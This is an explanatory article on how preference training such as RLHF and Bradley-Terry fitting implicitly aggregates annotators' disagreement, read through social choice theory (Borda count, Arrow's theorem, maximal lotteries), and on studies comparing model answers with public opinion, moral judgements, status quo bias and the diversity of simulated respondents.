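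It is also hard to tell which habits are biases, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that differences in how much annotators favour a feature can be measured from the votes, but not how much of the preference they all share is bias. If everyone prefers longer answers, the data look the same whether length makes answers better or everyone is biased towards it. Their correction removed 81% to 95% of the planted shift and about half of the extra length, but someone first had to decide which feature to correct for.

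Researchers have searched the training data for the source of one strange habit. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, including one of the smaller versions of Olmo 3, for a total of 20,000 stories, with requests as simple as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories featured a lighthouse, more than a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 such words. These words are rare in published novels and in Olmo 3's pretraining text.

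They turned up more often in Olmo 3's post-training data, in 3,053 of its 78,958 stories. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised training examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. All three figures are far below the share in the models' output. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency doesn't explain the pattern, and speculate that training steers models away from the many stories with copyrighted characters or sexual content, leaving harmless ones like the lighthouse keeper's. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites other research in which annotators preferred familiar text. But the story counts can't show that any annotator liked Elias, and people may not have done all of the rating.

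### When a model does the rating

Developers have replaced some human feedback with ratings by other models. Coyne notes that early studies found AI feedback about as effective as human feedback, and that it is much cheaper. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used collections from 2023, used GPT-4 instead of people to judge the answers. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 was right only 86% of the time on a standard test of such judgements, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest models.

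AI ratings weaken the claim that the trained model reflects the judgement of many people. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs they shared, and some of their individual quirks could cancel out. A single rating model applies the same quirks to every comparison, so its ratings aren't independent opinions, however many it produces. Its judgement comes from the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, but producing more ratings doesn't add anyone else's judgement.

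Written principles also affect whose judgement a model reflects. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of principles, such as the privacy rule quoted earlier. Coyne observes that an instruction such as "avoid harm" is so general that it hardly expresses the designers' preferences, whereas the principles in a constitution are usually specific enough to do so. The more specific the principles are, the more of the judgement comes from the few people who wrote them, and the less from the many writers from whose text the model learned what the words mean.

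### Asking the public

Some projects have tried to bring more people into these decisions. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked with 21 models and rated their answers. They also described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. Because the data link each rating to the person who gave it, researchers can study the disagreement that NVIDIA's procedure removes. The ranking of the models depended on who took part and what they talked about.

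For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, instead of rating its answers, and to vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of its ideas were also in Anthropic's own constitution. The model showed less bias than one that followed Anthropic's version in tests covering nine social categories, and did about as well in language and mathematics. In Coyne's terms, a rating model that applies such a constitution extends the judgement of the participants, not of the company's staff. However, selecting for broad support leaves out the questions on which the public is divided.

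In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the rules it had already written for how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. OpenAI decided which revisions to make, so the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but did not have the authority that Coyne describes.

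## What voting rule is hidden in preference training?

When annotators disagree about an answer, the reward model still has to give it a single score. Fitting the model therefore settles the disagreement, even if the developers never thought about how. A procedure that turns many people's judgements into one result is an aggregation rule, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. An election uses its rule openly, but in preference training the rule follows from the formula that engineers use to fit the scores. An and Du (2026) therefore describe such formulas as implicit aggregation rules in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

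### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is

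−ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer),

which has the same form as the penalty in pretraining.

The formula treats disagreement as random scatter around one true score. If annotators want different things, this assumption is false, but training still produces scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. In an election with ranked ballots, this amounts to giving a candidate one point for every rival that each voter ranks lower.

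The proof rests on the fact that, at the best fit, a tiny change in any one score no longer reduces the penalty. For each answer a, that condition is

sum over rivals c of P(a beats c) = sum over rivals c of the actual share who prefer a to c.

For each answer, the model's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must therefore equal the actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so answers with higher actual averages must get higher scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results, which is much older than language models.

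The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. If some answers appear more often than others, the result is still a kind of Borda count, but wins against the more frequent answers count for more. Real reward models are fitted to limited data and have to score answers that nobody compared, so Borda count only approximates what they do.

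### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours, they make fifteen choices in total. Red wins seven of them, five against green and two against blue. Blue wins six, three against red and three against green. Green wins two, both against blue. Red therefore has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

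Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices gives red a score of about 1.5, blue 1.2 and green 0, where only the differences matter.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red preferred to blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red preferred to green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue preferred to green | 60% | 78% |

No set of three scores can reproduce the actual shares. The best fit gets each colour's average right (red's is 70% in both columns) but predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

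Green affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without it, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score. Every voter places green directly below red, so green acts like a slightly worse copy that red always beats. Language models often produce such copies by wording the same answer in several ways. As Halpern and colleagues explain, adding near-copies can change the fitted scores, so the winner depends partly on which answers the model wrote for the annotators. One remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide how similar answers must be for this to apply.

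Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated choices. After RLHF, the model named red almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it named blue almost every time.

Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Many developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The scores then follow a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. Blue beats both its rivals, so it comes first. With the same five voters, keeping every individual choice would train the chatbot towards red, while first taking a majority vote on each pair would train it towards blue.

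So "what people prefer" is ambiguous even when everyone's preferences are known. Most voters would choose blue, but red wins more comparisons overall and nobody ranks it last. Borda count tends to favour such compromises over answers that some people love and others reject. That may suit a chatbot that has to serve all five people, though critics of the rule say it rewards blandness.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, can turn a narrow lead into near-certainty, although a term in its objective keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to

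old probability × e^(k × score),

where a larger k means stronger optimisation. If the model starts by naming each colour a third of the time, k = 1 gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. With k = 10, red gets about 95% and blue 5%, which is one reason why answers vary less after RLHF. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal result.

### Minorities and strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the well-off 80% loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning it would then help the average student by 1.2 units. But an answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons,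 so the reward model gives it the lower score.

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much the person cares. In the invented poll about the PSA test, sixty adults were mildly in favour and forty firmly against, so the average opinion leaned against the test. If the same people chose between "have the test" and "don't have it", the first answer would win by sixty to forty, and the result would be the same if the forty were only mildly against. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such choices, however many there are. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when disagreement behaves like random noise of the same kind for every answer, but it may not when a question matters far more to some people than to others.

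Ignoring strength of feeling also has advantages. The same researchers point out that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count limits the influence of such people, but it still gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour blue pretended to like red least, red would drop to four wins and green would rise to five, so blue would lead with six.

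In practice, people's choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are, because people choose inconsistently. Someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average value a training method can lose when people choose this way. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. A larger β makes choices more consistent. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any model could achieve divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 means that no value is lost.

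If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

When β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. The proof constructs a population whose votes don't reveal its best answer. For example, about 2.5% of people might value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everybody else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group votes for the special answer almost every time, while everybody else votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These votes cancel out, so every comparison comes out even and the data can't identify the special answer, although it is worth about two and a half times as much to the average person as any other.

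Borda count can do worse than this limit. Its distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, but it never exceeds the square of the limit, which is about 6.4 when β is 5. Gölz and colleagues found that if the model must also stay close to its starting point, the worst-case loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), showed that this happens only if the answers that annotators compared differ greatly from those the model tends to write. Without such a mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. Diverse preferences therefore look less damaging to RLHF than the 2025 result suggested. Both papers deal with worst cases, and neither measures how much average benefit an actual chatbot loses.

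### What a good rule should guarantee

Another way to judge an aggregation rule is to list properties, called axioms, that any reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two. First, if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. Second, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can express it, the scores should follow that ranking.

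They studied reward models that calculate a score as a weighted sum of an answer's features, and proved that the Bradley-Terry fit can violate both axioms. Borda count never violates the unanimity axiom, so the unanimity violation comes from the limits of the reward model. Changing the weight of one feature shifts the scores of every answer that has it, so the weights that best fit all the comparisons can misorder a pair of answers that everyone ranked the same way. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

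Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, but no rule can have every attractive property. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Borda count meets the first and last conditions but, as the green example showed, does not ignore irrelevant alternatives. Whoever chooses the formula for fitting scores therefore also chooses which property to give up.

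### Other ways to combine the choices

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the example with five voters, it picks blue every time. But majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The lottery then gives each colour a probability of one third. In the Gemma experiment, a model trained to approximate the lottery did the same, while the RLHF model chose green every time, although nothing in the votes favoured it.

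A method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery by making the model compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues proved that, in theory, it achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single comparisons, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point. But an answer that beats every rival by a bare majority still gets all the probability. The well-off students would still keep the Pell Grant out of the chatbot's answers, and the two voters who favour red would never see red chosen. Near-copies of an answer can still affect the result, although exact copies can't.

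Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which makes disagreement visible. The reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, so an answer that divides people can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable, but a wider spread. The researchers tested the method on Anthropic data in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their score ranges, the best distributional model preferred the harmful answer in 13%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68% to 66%.

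The improvement came from the pessimistic ranking, since ranking answers by the same model's average scores put the harmful one first in 32% of pairs. A developer therefore still has to decide how to handle the disagreement the method reveals. Ranking by the lowest plausible score makes sense for dangerous requests, but on a question of taste it would let a few people who hate an answer block it. The disagreement in the experiment also came from two sets of instructions, which is simpler than a conflict between people's values.

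Pluralistic alignment goes further and doesn't require a single verdict. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped annotators with similar preferences and fitted a reward model to each group, which improved results on summaries of Reddit posts. A chatbot with several such models could show several answers, look for a statement that all the groups accept, or follow the group closest to the user. It could also pick a group at random each time, with probability proportional to the group's size. With the five voters, this would produce red 40% of the time and blue 60%, matching their first choices.

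These approaches require developers to know which choices came from the same person. The PRISM data includes this information, but many datasets don't. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences. Someone also has to decide which groups to represent and when to follow the user's own preferences instead. A chatbot that always followed the user's preferences might narrow what its users hear and reinforce what they already think. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that several of these alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of their links to social choice theory are unsettled.

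### Is preference training really an election?

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against applying results about elections directly to preference training. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the theory usually assumes that every voter ranks all of them. A chatbot could give a practically unlimited number of answers, and each annotator compares only a few. An election also ends with a winner, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen.

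Some of the usual tests of a voting rule make little sense under these conditions. For example, the requirement that the majority's first choice must win doesn't apply when the aim is to score every possible answer. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are so many alternatives. An annotator who wanted to misreport a preference would rarely know which false choice would help.

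Their objection is a good reason not to read a chatbot's answer as the winner of a Borda count. A reward model trained only on NVIDIA's comparisons, which leave out medical advice, would have to score an answer about the PSA test by extrapolating from other subjects. But the choices it extrapolates from still contain disagreement. If some annotators prefer a firm recommendation and others prefer a balanced list of risks, the fitted scores have to favour one style over the other. Dai and Fleisig themselves divide the task into combining preferences and extending them to new answers, and observe that research has concentrated almost entirely on the second. Ge and colleagues found that a model can reverse a unanimous preference, which happens because one set of weights has to do both. The Borda theorem is therefore much better at describing how training tends to resolve disagreement than at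 predicting any particular answer.

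## How closely do model answers match what people think?

Researchers don't need to know how a company trained a model to test whether its answers summarise what a population thinks. They can give the model the questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed. If the summary reading is right, the model's typical answer should at least be close to the population's typical answer.

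### Measuring agreement

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out a method that later studies have adapted. They show the model a multiple-choice question with answers labelled A, B, C and so on, and record the probability it gives to each letter as the next token. They leave out any option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%. They can then compare these probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer.

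Suppose a survey asks whether a healthy man of sixty should have a PSA test, with these invented results.

| | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Model | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0% |

The Wasserstein distance between the two rows is the least work needed to turn one into the other, if moving everything by one answer counts as 1. Here, 15% has to move from "probably" to "definitely", 30% from "probably" to "probably not", and 10% from there to "definitely not". The distance is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.10, or 0.55. With four answers it can't exceed 3, so the agreement score is

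1 − 0.55/3 = 0.82.

Santurkar and colleagues average this score over all questions, and a perfect match scores 1.

The model in the example gets the most common answer right but loses points because it gives that answer too often. A model that gave each answer 25% of the time, regardless of the question, would score 0.90. The score measures how well a model matches both the centre and the spread of opinion, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has the centre wrong.

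### The first surveys

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. Every group's answers were closer to the public's than any model's were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

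The results for two OpenAI models, a base model and a later one trained with human feedback, show how agreement varied between groups.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model agreed less with all four groups, but the drop was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes. Part of the drop came from how little the model's answers varied. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. The scoring method may also explain why ada, a small base model, agreed best with every group in the table, because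 a model with only weak preferences among the answers is never scored as very far from any group.

The groups whose opinions best matched the answers of OpenAI's later models resembled the mostly young, educated contractors who rated InstructGPT. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated the models it sold. AI21's model with human feedback still resembled the base models, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. Human feedback therefore doesn't push answers in the same political direction for every model or on every topic.

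*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The paper used a different distance measure, which ignores the order of the answer options. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian didn't make its answers most similar to those of Russians.

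On some questions, the model's answers were far from those of every country the researchers cite. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues were surprised that the amount of human feedback did not strongly affect whose opinions the model's answers resembled. The people who gave that feedback roughly matched the American population, unlike OpenAI's contractors, which may be one reason the result differs from OpinionQA's.

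### Moral dilemmas

Early comparisons of moral judgement also found that models matched the direction of people's preferences better than their strength. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be stronger. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also differed from human preferences in other ways. Models can reproduce inconsistencies in human judgement too. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they must personally push the victim, and *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in two versions of GPT-3.5.

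These results may depend heavily on how researchers presented the choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with reordered answers and different prompts, so this objection is weaker against OpinionQA.

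A later study deliberately varied the wording. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also depended on whether a given choice required a "yes" or a "no". *OMIT the Action* (2026) notes that the evidence on inaction came from only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few families of models.

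### Do newer models agree with people, or with each other?

Models can take different political positions, which is a reason to doubt that they simply summarise the web text their developers have in common. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), four models voted on the full texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly had adopted. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, Claude Sonnet often abstained, and DeepSeek opposed them most often. Differences in post-training are a plausible cause, though the study didn't isolate one.

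Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States was the furthest from all four models. This is consistent with the finding that an earlier model resembled the American public, because governments cast these votes. The models often endorsed broad humanitarian or arms-control principles that American diplomats had rejected as part of a larger package. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic link between the environmental attitudes of 31 models and the models' origin or size. But the answers shifted towards whatever ideology the user professed, which makes a model's typical opinion harder to identify.

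### Does a model accept what most people accept?

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, state a testable version of the assumption behind the summary reading. The more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model should be to accept it. This assumption extends frequency matching from pretraining to finished assistants.

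The 4,407 statements came from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, AI datasets and online participants. They ranged from "A ball is round" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The researchers had 2,046 people, almost all in the United States, rate the statements through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 50 statements, so each statement received about 23 ratings. Raters said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers then asked 35 models, from small open ones to GPT-5, the same two questions in separate chats.

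In the first analysis, each model counted as one more participant. Its score combined how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority. The models averaged 72%, and the best, an open model called Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82%. The median participant outscored 25 of the 35 models, and Mixtral outscored only 64.5% of participants. But some majorities were thin. For example, only 12 of 21 people agreed that success is mostly showing up, so a model that rejected the statement agreed with nearly half of them.

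Within most model families, larger models tended to score higher. But a model's score was not significantly related to its rating on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Users can evidently prefer a model's answers for reasons unrelated to how often it shares the majority's beliefs.

The second analysis treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. A statement scores highly if nearly everyone judges it the same way and expects others to do so. For example, 86% of participants agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 95% expected most others to agree. Consensus is zero at an even split and one at unanimity, so here it is 2 × |0.86 − 0.5|, or about 0.73. The statement's score is

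√(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83.

In the population imagined from GPT-3.5's answers, 95% agreed but only 40% expected others to, which gives 0.60.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely these scores matched across all the statements. They split the human participants at random into two halves, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. The best models had correlations of 0.41 to 0.43 with people, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for the newer GPT-4o. Each half gave only about a dozen ratings per statement, which made its scores noisy, so a perfect model could have had a correlation above 0.60.

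This score measures how strong a consensus is, whichever side it favours, so GPT-4o's low figure doesn't mean that it rejects what most people believe. Many models gave "yes" a probability close to 0% or 100%, even for statements that divided people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible. The assumption therefore predicts fairly well which side a model will take, but is much worse at predicting how strongly the model will favour it.

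### The same policy, proposed or already in place

*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, *Environmental Research Communications*, 2026) describes a tendency of chatbots to favor whichever policy is already in place. For example, if a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, the chatbot advises against it. If the rule already exists and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

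ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how researchers tested six chatbots on 24 policy scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of each trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot. Another AI model sorted the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan existed and about 34% when it was new. Two models released in 2026 showed the same pattern. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so the models differed much less in this tendency than in their votes on UN resolutions.

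People do something similar. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2025), Andersson, Timmons and colleagues asked 800 people to rate a town layout that gave priority to walking and cycling. Those who read that the layout already existed gave it an average of 5.47 out of 7, compared with 4.68 among those who read that it was only planned. Opposition was under 10% in the first group and almost 25% in the second. The effect appeared in three further experiments. But opponents were a minority in both groups, so a chatbot that reported the majority view would have given the same advice in either case.

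Pilli and Nallur (2026) made a closer comparison in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* by giving people and models the same decisions. When a chatbot presented one way of dividing a road-safety budget as the existing one, the share of people choosing it rose from 14% to 51%. The effect was smaller in a choice between two jobs and absent in a choice between investments. GPT-4.1, told to answer as each participant, showed the effect in the same two decisions only, but its effect in the job decision was about six times as large as the human one (standardized effect sizes of 2.78 and 0.46). The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which may explain some of this difference because it can turn a slight preference for the existing option into a unanimous one.

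Human bias could therefore explain the direction of the chatbots' advice, though perhaps not its strength. The policy results that Wynes and colleagues report compare two wordings, so they don't show how people would answer the same 24 dilemmas. Models may also pick up a bias from descriptions of it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models showed more loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, after reading a report that people had it. The effect changed little whether the report described fewer than 50 people or more than 10,000. If training has a similar effect, models could pick up status quo bias partly from psychologists' writing about it and partly from the opinions of people who have it.

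The same project compared car recommendations with what people buy. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, electric cars made up a smaller share of recommendations than of sales. This may be because the chatbots learned from older text, as sales can change faster than the body of writing about them. The researchers found no clear status quo bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

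### Stating an opinion and predicting one

All these results depend on whether the researchers asked a model for its own answer or asked it to predict what a group thinks. *ChronoCulture* (2026), for example, asks models how most people in France would respond to the claim that society worries too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. Surveys show that the correct prediction was "agree" for 2010 and "disagree" for 2020, but there is no comparable answer key for whether the claim itself is right.

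Models can predict a group's opinions more accurately when asked to estimate percentages than when asked to answer as members of the group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 political questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each question and group, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group, and separately asked it to estimate the percentage who would choose each answer. The estimates were closer to the real results in 77% of the 1,680 cases. They also had a more accurate average in 73%, so the lack of variation among the simulated people doesn't fully explain the difference. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American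 Climate Opinions*, also found that simulated people varied too little.

A model asked to predict a group's answers can still produce a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. That rose to 74% when they asked how someone from Russia would answer, but only about 31% of Russians chose this answer, much the same share as among Americans.

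People's predictions of what others think are also related to their own views. In 1977 experiments that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreates, students tended to overestimate how many others would choose as they did. Nguyen and colleagues found that models gave different answers to "do you agree?" and "would most people agree?" only about 10% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that success is mostly showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

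The summary reading is a claim about ordinary answers, such as the chatbot's reply to the man of sixty, so its main test is how a model answers when it isn't told to speak for a group. A model that predicts public opinion accurately has learned about that opinion, but its own answers may still differ, just as a pollster can know what voters think and advise against it. The model might even have memorised the poll. GPT-4o mini's training data extended seven months beyond the release of the survey that Gong and colleagues used, and they couldn't rule out that the data included summaries of the results.

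Comparing a model's answers with a survey leaves some doubt about pooling, because a view's influence in training depends on how much text expresses it, not how many people hold it. To test the assumption that Nguyen and colleagues describe, researchers would have to count endorsements of each statement in the training text and compare those counts with the model's answers. This is possible in principle for models with open training data, such as Olmo 3.

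## Why do model answers vary less than human ones?

A model can match a population's average opinion without reproducing its disagreement. If a hundred simulated people all answered 4 in the invented poll about the PSA test, their average would be exactly right, but their answers wouldn't show that the real group was split between people mildly in favour and people firmly against.

### Simulated people agree too much

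Professional philosophers disagree about a great deal, so they are a good test of whether models preserve disagreement. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms and where and when they took their doctorates, and had the models answer 100 questions from a survey of the profession as each philosopher would. Shi and Haupt placed every answer on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance, the average squared distance from the mean answer. The variance per question averaged 0.062 among the real philosophers and 0.026 to 0.043 among the simulated ones, depending on the model.

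The models tended to generate the same views for specialists in the same field. Shi and Haupt also trained a small Llama model on philosophers' real answers to an earlier survey. This made the relationships between its answers more realistic but reduced the variance of those answers from 0.042 to 0.028.

Some of the gap may come from the method. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which can turn a 60% majority among philosophers with the same profile into a unanimous answer. The real philosophers also answered only about a fifth of the questions, while the models answered between 36% and 70%, so the two sets of answers don't fully correspond.

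Models also understate the variety within other groups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It reports that models both misportray groups, by getting their members' views wrong, and flatten them, by making their members too much alike. Only flattening reduces the spread of answers, and a comparison of averages would miss it.

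Discussion between simulated people can reduce disagreement further. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao matched each group with a group of chatbots, and each chatbot started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which makes their agreement hard to measure, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when a DeepSeek model answered in its ordinary chat mode and 96% when it used its reasoning mode.

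This agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. In a separate test on the original puzzle, Shao stopped the chatbots from seeing one another's messages. Full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The chat versions had mostly followed one another, while the reasoning versions mostly reached the same answer separately, despite starting from different ones.

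### Do different models give the same answers?

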